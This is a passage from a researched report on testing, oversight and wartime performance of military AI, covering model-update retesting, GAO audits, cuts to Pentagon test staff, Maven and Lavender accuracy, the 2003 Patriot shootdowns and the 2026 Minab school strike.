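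Automatic checks for unusual data are faster because nobody has to label anything. But Rainey and colleagues found false alarms with such checks, so a warning is a good reason to check more detections by hand rather than relying on the warning alone.

### A model that changes every few weeks

Developers update models often, partly in response to what monitoring finds. When an enemy fields a new decoy, for example, developers need to retrain the detector quickly, and Directive 3000.09 requires tests to confirm that they can. JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviours after an update, partly to catch "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses an earlier ability as it learns a new one.

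US testers must check that changes to a weapon haven't weakened critical safety features. An autonomous weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets become substantially different from those that senior officials approved. A team that updates its weapon every month will repeatedly have to decide what counts as "substantially different", so it would be wise to agree on a definition before the first update, while nobody is waiting for the new version.

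Suppose a supplier retrains the drone detector every four weeks, producing 13 versions a year. It takes about 3,000 error-free trials to support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000, so collecting new trials for every version would require 39,000 a year. The old model's scores don't apply to the new one, but testers can avoid most of this work by running the new model on the same labelled images overnight.

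When an image-recognition tool is updated, testers should compare the old and new versions image by image. An update might raise accuracy on 5,000 images from 90% to 91%, a net gain of 50 correct answers. But it could do so by correcting 300 errors and introducing 250 new ones. If most of the new errors involve launchers, the update may be worse for the unit despite its higher score. Operators would also have to unlearn what they knew about the old version's mistakes.

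Small losses can also add up. If testers accept any version within one percentage point of the last, accuracy could fall by 13 points in a year without a failed test. To prevent this, they can compare each version with both its predecessor and the version first approved.

Hidden images also become less useful with repeated use. Developers learn something from each score about which changes raise it, and after enough rounds they are choosing versions that scored well partly by luck, as in the example with 20 versions. Testers can slow this by reporting only whether a version passed and by replacing some images each time. The US manual already calls for the independent set to grow.

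How much to repeat depends on what changed. The table gives a reasonable division for the drone detector.

| Change | What testers should repeat | What they can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more pictures of the same vehicles | All hidden-image tests, with confidence checked under each condition, and a short test on the drone | Labelled images, and operator trials if the errors and scores look similar |
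| A new vehicle type | The same tests, plus new hidden images of that vehicle and others like it | Labelled images of the older vehicles |
| A new camera | Tests on new images from that camera, the full system test and a field trial | The list of conditions and the trial plan |
| A new way of displaying confidence | Operator trials | Tests of the model alone |
| A different supplier's model | Every stage | Labelled images and test plans |

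A separate monitor with a fixed limit, such as a minimum altitude, needs little retesting if neither it nor the aircraft has changed.

The unit can also run a new version silently beside the old one on live video. If the two versions agree on 97% of 10,000 detections, analysts can focus on the 300 disagreements. They should still check a sample of the agreements, because both versions may make the same mistake. If performance drops after the switch, the unit can return to the old version, but this helps only if the update caused the drop. If the enemy changed its camouflage, the old version may do even worse.

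Commercial language models are harder to retest because an outside company decides when and how they change. The buyer may not know what went into the training, so testers have little basis for assuming that an updated model can still do everything the previous version could. The US Defense Department nevertheless aims to adopt new models within 30 days of their release. Testers can rerun thousands of stored questions in that time, but they would struggle to organise a new field trial and act on its results.

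### Planning tools and the shortage of benchmarks

Testers of planning tools often have no known correct answers to check the output against. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, cite research that found that few tactical or operational models had been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. They recommend more scrutiny for a tool that forecasts an uprising than for one that calculates where a missile will land. They are also wary of chatbots that vendors advertise for uses ranging from identifying enemy units to sending commands to a drone. Users are likely to use such a system for tasks on which nobody has tested it.

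Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of CSIS found that defence accounts for only about 2% of AI evaluation efforts. Defence benchmarks mostly cover narrow subjects such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and largely leave out targeting, logistics, intelligence fusion and command. The 2% figure can't include classified tests unknown to outsiders, and it doesn't account for the quality of the benchmarks. Still, a headquarters choosing between two language models has little public evidence about how well either would do the headquarters' work.

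Through its AI Quantified program, DARPA is looking for mathematical ways to guarantee what AI models, including generative ones, can do. If it succeeds, there would be less need to test every task separately. But a guarantee based on test questions would still depend on an assumption about how closely those questions resemble the ones a staff will ask in war.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) offers advice that commanders can use without waiting for better benchmarks. It says they should decide in advance when, where and for what purpose staff may use a decision support system. Operators should train on the system's limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination. Units should renew their certification regularly and share performance figures with data scientists and testers. CSET also recommends that units appoint a responsible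 AI officer to record flaws, mistakes and harm, as the services already report accidents.

These recommendations extend existing safety practice to AI, but CSET offers no trial showing that they reduce errors. Examinations and certification also depend on someone knowing the tool's weaknesses, and nobody may yet know those of a new planning tool. The incident log could be the most useful of the five measures because it would supply real cases for future tests. It should record ordinary use as well as mistakes, so that the error rate can be calculated. Twelve errors in 100 recommendations would be a reason to stop using a tool, but 12 in 10,000 might be better than the staff could manage without it.

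## Audits and surveys of military AI safeguards

The best public evidence on how many military projects follow written testing rules comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In October 2026, GAO published a study of "Responsible AI", the US Defense Department's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. It found that safeguards were missing or uncertain in several of the ten projects it examined, and that the office in charge of the policy had filled fewer than a third of its posts.

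### Ten projects

The policy has six basic aims, or tenets, and a 2022 plan lists 64 tasks for carrying them out. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a central AI office provides guidance, while the armed services and defence agencies do most of the work.

GAO surveyed ten of these organisations between June and August 2025: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. Each answered questions about one AI project. According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), three of the projects involved target recognition or seeing through camouflage. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives these results.

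| Answer | Respondents out of ten |
|---|---|
| No requirements for the project matched the tenets | 4 |
| Didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs | 3 |
| Had not identified the project's operational risks | 4 |
| Had set up an oversight body in written guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| Had taken steps to set up oversight activities in guidance | 7 |

In military purchasing, a requirement is a formal statement of what a system must do, and testers check the finished system against it. A project with no requirement that matches the tenets could still produce a safe system, because its engineers may have chosen to measure accuracy in snow anyway. But nobody would have to reject the system if it performed badly in snow.

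The other seven respondents said monitoring would take place. "Don't know" is a weaker answer than "no", and the person who filled in GAO's form may not have handled monitoring.

The figures on oversight look better, but they cover only what the organisations had written down. They do not show whether oversight boards ever saw error rates.

Some respondents also described practical obstacles, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems. The Air Force reported that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their models.

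### How far ten cases go

The department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials told GAO that the real number was probably higher. The survey therefore covered less than 3% of them. GAO cautions that the results don't apply to the whole department.

The survey shows that at least four projects had no requirements matching the tenets, but it can't show how common this gap is. Across all 378 projects, the share without such requirements could be anywhere from 1%, if these four are the only ones, to 98%, if only the other six have them.

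GAO's ten projects weren't a random sample, so the selection could have biased the results either way. The department would look better than it is if officials offered projects they were proud of, and worse if the selection favored new or risky ones. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share between about 12% and 74%. A random sample of 60 with the same proportion would narrow that range to roughly 28% to 53%.

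The answers are also self-reports, and the survey didn't measure accuracy. A project could have every safeguard on the list and still misidentify most missile launchers in overhead images. The survey can't show the effects of the department's later push for speed either, because the respondents answered months before the January 2026 strategy.

### The office in charge

A 2023 memo gave the department's Responsible AI Division ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026, the division had filled three of them. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the department restructured its AI office. In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were unfinished.

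The council where the services and agencies discuss Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four organisations told GAO that they had problems during the gap that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and had difficulty finding out what others had done. The council has no charter that sets how often it must meet, so it could easily lapse again.

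GAO recommended that the department write a charter and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed to both by email. EconoTimes reported in late October that both recommendations were still open, with no completion date. The department seems unlikely to deal with the shortage while its officials expect to leave the posts empty.

Until August 2025 the AI office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, and it now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. On November 13, 2026 the department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). A presidential order in September had told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the new name doesn't mean that the office has a new kind of technology.

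According to the announcement, existing programs would continue without interruption. But *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found that the office's new website named only its head and principal deputy. Spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for combining intelligence and supporting command. Units may still know whom to call about a fault, but Congress and the public have a harder time finding out who is responsible.

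### Fewer people to check the tests

Two other GAO reports cover weapons testing in general, including AI-enabled weapons. One of them, *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), compared the department's policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated rounds, use detailed digital models of the product and keep asking users for feedback. The department's policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but its policies for the two purchasing routes that take most of the weapons budget largely left them out.

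GAO made 13 recommendations. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Navy rejected the recommendation that test plans set out how to get continuing feedback from users, according to Military.com's *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). That feedback would be particularly useful for AI tools, because operators may be the first to see a model performing poorly against a new decoy.

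GAO also disputes that testing is the main reason weapons arrive late. It traces many of the problems that testers find, which programs often blame for delays, to optimistic plans made years earlier. Skipping tests would not fix such problems, for example a sensor that the plan wrongly assumed would work.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the department's operational test office, which oversees trials of weapons in realistic conditions. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons, but the order didn't list them. It limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and was meant to save more than $300 million a year.

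The order also ended contractor support within a week, although the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days. The contractors had filled gaps in the staff's expertise, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group POGO.

The office later regained some posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives these numbers of authorised civilian positions.

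| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts of the original staff differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, and Military Times (2025) gives 94 staff in all. By any of these counts, the office lost more than half its people. The cyber team has recovered almost completely, but the land warfare team has 5 posts, down from 19.

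The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. There were about three programs per civilian post before the staff cut, almost six just after it and, if the total was still 173, about four in January 2026. The workload per post has risen less than the staff cut alone would suggest, partly because the office dropped programs that the department had cancelled or merged, and others that officials decided no longer needed oversight.

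Staff who assess weapons told GAO that they now had more programs, or programs in fields they didn't know well. They warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Those staff have an interest in a larger office, and they were describing a risk rather than defects they had counted. But GAO itself found that the cuts limit how widely and closely the office can oversee testing, though it also found that some processes had become more streamlined. In June 2026 the office was reviewing its staffing and workload in response to questions from Congress.

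### How quickly to field new models

In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It also calls for removing "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. In a speech published by Air University, Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

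The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) followed in June. It calls for the most advanced models "without delay" but sets no deadline in days. It also requires agencies to test AI systems and ensure they are reliable, and gives officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for review.

The case for fielding a new model quickly is strongest when it is better than the old one. Each week of delay then leads to avoidable errors, some of which may kill soldiers or civilians. The memorandum makes a similar argument, that AI can protect troops and reduce harm to civilians. Enemies also change their methods, so a slow test may measure how well a tool handles decoys they no longer use. The strategy proposes giving operators the tools and collecting their feedback within days, which could reveal faults that a test range wouldn't.

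The evidence for this case is mostly about slowness and demand. GAO found that the department expected 79 major weapons programs to take an average of about 12 years to deliver their first capabilities. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says the department has long deployed too little AI. ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* cites Michael as saying that users of GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial models, rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. This growth shows that people will use new tools when they get them, but it doesn't measure how often the tools are wrong. The strategy states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment" but gives no estimate of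 either.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) make the opposing case in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, though they think parts of the old bureaucracy were overdue for removal. They argue that the department will gain little from fielding a model quickly if nobody has worked out where it fails, because operators will learn not to trust it and will work around it. They also worry that operators will defer to a fluent model that supplies precise coordinates. These worries are compatible, because operators who don't know where a tool fails can trust it too much until it makes a mistake, and too little afterwards.

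Kane and Chaudhry cite an April 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those models are now well out of date. Kane and Chaudhry also report that the department missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. The missed deadline suggests that removing barriers hasn't been enough to produce results on time, but it doesn't show that poor testing caused the delay.

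There is less evidence that operators bypass untested tools. Fortune (2026) describes a survey in which more than half of workers had bypassed AI tools, but it covered the general workforce, and the tools weren't necessarily untested. The West Point experiment offers better support, since cadets relied more on an adviser described as extensively tested. The F-16 test pilots' concern about false alarms also supports this. But GenAI.mil's growth shows that many staff will adopt a tool quickly, at least for office work.

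Which side is right depends heavily on how soon someone notices a bad model. Suppose a unit handles 1,000 cases a month and its old model gets 100 wrong. A new model would probably get 60 wrong, but it has a one-in-five chance of a hidden fault that would raise that to 300. A three-month test would find the fault.

If the new model is sound, fielding it at once prevents 40 errors a month for three months. Allowing for the 20% chance that it is faulty, this prevents 96 errors on average. A faulty model adds 200 errors a month until the unit notices and switches back. If that takes two weeks, the fault adds 20 errors on average, so fielding at once is better. If it takes six months, the fault adds 240 errors on average, so testing first is better. The two policies do equally well if it takes about ten weeks.

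The case for speed therefore depends heavily on monitoring, and in GAO's survey three of ten respondents didn't know whether their project would have it. If a model drafts routine reports, a careful reader may catch a fault within days, and 30 days is a reasonable goal. Errors by a tool that identifies targets can go unnoticed for much longer, so its deployment should wait for realistic tests unless the unit has a reliable way to find errors in use.

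The department's structure offers limited protection if officials misjudge this. The under secretary for research and engineering now oversees the AI office, the board that waives requirements, and testing during development. The operational test office is separate. By law, it must approve operational test plans for major weapons programs, and the board can't waive that requirement. But the office has lost half its civilian posts.

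### Anthropic and autonomous weapons

The 2026 dispute between the department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was partly about reliability and partly about who decides how the military may use the models. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and it tried to enforce limits on how the department used Claude. The department held that it should be able to use models for any lawful purpose. In its January strategy, it had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. The June memorandum added the safety argument that no company should be able to disable a system that troops depend on.

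The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in October the company asked a federal appeals court to reconsider its challenge to that label, according to Bot Mutiny. In May the department had increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry say it did not make a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate models.

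Anthropic knows more than the department about how its models behave in training and internal tests, but less about the weapon, the mission and the safeguards around them. A company that can withdraw a model during an operation creates a risk that no accuracy test would measure. Still, a legal right to use a model doesn't make it reliable, and the department's own directive requires realistic tests before it fields an autonomous weapon. Those tests could show whether Anthropic is right about today's models, though they wouldn't settle whether a supplier should have a veto.

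## Wartime records: error rates, civilian harm and accident inquiries

Tests can only estimate how a tool will perform in war, and there is little public evidence of how tools have performed there. That evidence is mainly a few accuracy figures for US and Israeli systems, one before-and-after count of civilian deaths, and inquiries into accidents. Accuracy fell sharply in unfamiliar terrain, as the laboratory experiments would suggest. Patriot missile crews had no warning from their system when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Even when a system does give a warning, a strike may still go ahead. According to CNN's sources, targeting software had warned that its intelligence was old before a US strike hit a school in Iran in 2026.

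### Accuracy figures for Maven and Lavender

Project Maven began in 2017 as a US Defense Department effort to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. The name now also covers Palantir's Maven Smart System, so an accuracy figure for the image recognition doesn't apply to other information on the platform, such as an old record of a building's use.

The reported accuracy of Project Maven's models varied widely by location. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives a figure of about 80% one week into the first combat trials, in the Middle East. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that models that had a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had only 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. The models also performed poorly in snow in Ukraine and on Russian tanks that had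 lost their turrets. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the book puts the first models' accuracy below 30% in new terrain and at times below 10%.

According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Bloomberg put Maven's accuracy in snow below 30%. Developers have had more than two years to improve the models, so these figures are out of date. It is also unclear whether missed objects and false alarms both counted as errors.

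Maven could help analysts even though it was less accurate than they were. The analysts got 16 of every 100 objects wrong. If Maven's errors were unrelated to theirs, it would be right on about 10 of those 16, but wrong on about 34 of the 84 they got right. An analyst who always deferred to Maven would therefore introduce far more errors than they corrected. To pick out the 10 objects that Maven could correct, the analyst would need useful confidence scores.

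These published figures don't include Maven's confidence scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the scores fell along with accuracy in the jungle and the snow. An operator there would most need to know this.

A correct detection can also lead to a wrong strike. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the strike was wrong, but a test of Maven's accuracy would still count the detection as a success because there was a vehicle.

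In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published an account of Israel's Lavender system based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people. Intelligence staff had checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found about 90% of them correct, and the army then allowed its wide use. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

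If the 90% accuracy figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had no link to a militant group. The real number could be higher. One source said the size of the list kept changing with the score needed to get onto it. Lowering that threshold adds people the system is less sure about, so an error rate measured at a high threshold will be too low for the longer list. The magazine also reported that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, such as civil defence workers. A check that used the same loose definition of a militant would have counted such people as correctly identified.

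The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify each target. The dispute is mostly about how people used the output. A 10% error rate might be tolerable if analysts carefully investigate each lead, but not if officers approve each target in 20 seconds.

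### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, and the news site The Intercept published a comparison of US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there. They used Manson's reporting to date the arrival to December 2017, and compared the two years on either side. Bot Mutiny gives their main figures, and the third row of the table follows from the first two.

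| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum number of civilian deaths more than tripled, while the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so it could have contributed to those 35 deaths even if it was as accurate as the analysts it helped.

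The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The rate rose from about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five), but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

Several other things changed at almost the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased civilian deaths even without AI. The analysis acknowledges such factors and says firm conclusions are almost impossible without information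 about which strikes used AI.

The number of strikes is also uncertain. According to a 2024 analysis on Hiiraan Online, Airwars may attribute strikes by other forces in Somalia to the United States. If that happened more often in the later period, the table would overstate the rise in US strikes, and perhaps in deaths.

To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to know which strikes used it and compare them with other strikes carried out under the same rules against similar targets. Failing that, they could compare Somalia with a country where the rules loosened at the same time but Maven wasn't yet in use. Somalia is also a poor test of how Maven performs over unfamiliar terrain, because developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of Somali drone video.

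The same gaps affect claims that AI protects civilians. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, and the figures don't suggest a reduction, though deaths might have risen even more without it.

### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Accident inquiries can reveal causes that are not visible in totals. The Patriot is a US ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies radar tracks by features such as speed, height and flight path, and can either recommend firing or fire by itself. It used rules written by engineers, not machine learning, but its errors in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were similar to those common in machine-learning classifiers.

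On 23 March a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The track looked to the Patriot crew like a missile coming straight at them. The system sent a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence and killed both of the Tornado's airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

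The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes. The Patriot's rule for recognising these missiles was very broad, covering types from all over the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only indirect contact with headquarters and a poor picture of what was in the air. Their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry also judged that the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was about to change.

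Waiting would have been a form of abstention, but if the track had been a real missile, a short delay could have killed the crew. The system classified the track without indicating how loosely it fitted the category, so the crew couldn't weigh the danger of waiting against the chance of a mistake.

US commanders then tightened control over firing. Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how crews began to keep their launchers on standby, so that a battery couldn't fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April a Patriot unit detected what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution, but the battery was still set to fire automatically, so it launched. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

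US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, concluded that the crews had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. According to Scharre, the missile track was false, possibly because nearby Patriot radars had interfered with one another. Either way, the new safeguard failed because its users misunderstood what the next step would do.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a US advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance and noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main campaign, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Even if the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. Engineers who tested it mainly against missiles would not have seen this problem.

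The panel criticised the identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between air defence units, and a way of operating that relied too heavily on automation. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a manual switch is not enough for this, because crews who mostly watch an automatic system lose the skill to overrule it. He thought the Army had been slow to change their training. The inquiries can't establish an error rate for Patriot, but they trace the causes in enough detail for engineers and trainers to act on them.

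### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The best-supported death toll is 157, including 123 children, from the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). The local prosecutor and Amnesty International each counted 156. Higher figures, such as 168, came mainly from reports in the first weeks.

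*UN Report* (2026) rejected the possibility that the missile had hit the school by accident during an attack on the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Someone had chosen the school building as an aim point, apparently because a US record still described it as part of the base. The report found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

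That description had once been true. Satellite analysis by Amnesty, described in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), found that the building was inside the base until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances had been added by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017.

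According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, a US analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the official record. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and the GAO had flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

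The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there. Newer pictures would have helped, but the old ones probably contained enough evidence for someone who did not assume that the site was military.

Several later checks could have caught the mistake. Reviewers normally look over planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for software to compare old and new images, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is also unclear whether it ordered target vetting, an optional and more thorough check of the underlying intelligence.

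The most important report on self-assessment comes from CNN. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN's sources said that the military's target-development platform had alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". A later CNN article carried by KEYT says senior commanders decided to ignore the alerts as they rushed to provide targets for the start of the war.

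#### What Maven did

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 within a month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The Maven Smart System helped the US military attack on this scale. Senior officials said the military used it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Anthropic's Claude model ran inside Maven. Earlier reports credited Claude with suggesting about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that it helps identify points of interest and doesn't create targets directly.

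Maven's exact role in Minab isn't public. Albergotti's sources say the base would have been a "deliberate" target, one that people had selected in advance and kept on a list built over decades. They say the military uses AI mostly to find moving or unknown targets. But a former official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said intelligence agencies build their target databases on Maven. The official said that once analysts have entered a site, nobody necessarily reviews it again until commanders consider a strike.

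These accounts can all be true. People may have entered the record years ago. The platform may then have stored it, ranked it and matched it to a weapon without any AI model assessing whether the building was a school.

#### What changed afterwards

The reported changes mostly involve more software. Some targeting experts want systems to compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person. After the Los Angeles Times report, the Defense Department announced an AI agent initiative along these lines, according to The Decoder. Such a check could help a great deal, but commanders still wouldn't have to read what the connected databases contain. A rule requiring old records to be vetted would address that more directly.

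According to Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the department had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm under a 2022 plan, but eliminated the positions under Hegseth before the accident. Nobody can know whether they would have found the school, but checking for civilians near targets was the kind of work they did.

### Human error, database error or reliance on AI

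Albergotti reports that in the weeks after the strike, several people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. They said analysts failed to notice changes in satellite images and missed public information about the school, or failed to enter it in the database. Even Iranian business listings included the school. They thought AI was unlikely to make such a mistake and that using more of it might have prevented the strike.

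Later reporting gave AI a larger role. The Defense Department has not released its inquiry, but O'Connor writes that multiple media reports, citing US officials, attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The public accounts don't explain what form the over-reliance took. Planners may have assumed that the platform had already checked its records, which would be the automation bias seen in the experiments on advice. Or Maven may have helped produce more targets than people could review.

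Human error and over-reliance on AI could both have contributed, but the evidence for human error is much more specific. Reporters have described the old record, the disconnected note and the alerts. Nobody has published evidence that an AI model classified the school as military or recommended it over other targets. The claim that AI would have caught the error is also untested, because nobody has shown that the image-comparison software would have flagged this building.

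A similar accident happened in May 1999, long before modern AI, when US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then the director of the CIA, told Congress that planners had been aiming at a Yugoslav arms agency, and that none of the databases used to validate targets had the embassy's correct location. A bad record can cause a disaster without Maven, but Maven increases the number of records that can lead to strikes in a day.

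Lack of time is a weaker excuse for not checking a fixed site than a moving one. The school had been in the same place for years, so analysts could have checked the record well before the war. Even just before the first day's strikes, 50 analysts working 12 hours each could have spent 36 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. That is probably enough time to look at a recent image and search a public map, though not to investigate fully. The wider argument over fielding AI quickly doesn't resolve this, because a unit can adopt new software at once and still check its old records.

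### Could self-assessment have caught the old record?

A confidence score from an image detector would not have caught the error, because the record gave the wrong use for the building. A check for unfamiliar inputs would probably have failed too, because a walled building in an Iranian city is not unusual.

Software can, however, become less confident in a record as it ages. If a fraction $r$ of sites changes use each year, the chance that a record is still correct after $t$ years is

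$$P(\text{still correct}) = (1-r)^t.$$

If 1% of sites change each year, about 96 of every 1,000 ten-year-old records would be out of date. If only 0.1% change, about 10 would be. The military could estimate this yearly rate of change, $r$, by rechecking a random sample of old records, which would cost little compared with the strikes that rely on them.

An alert based on age alone would still be crude. The table uses made-up numbers to compare two possible warnings for 1,000 targets, 10 of which are no longer military. It assumes each check takes 30 minutes of work.

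| Warning | Targets flagged | Wrong records caught | Time needed for checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record is more than five years old | 600 | 10 of 10 | 300 hours |
| The record conflicts with a public map or another database | 30 | 8 of 10 | 15 hours |

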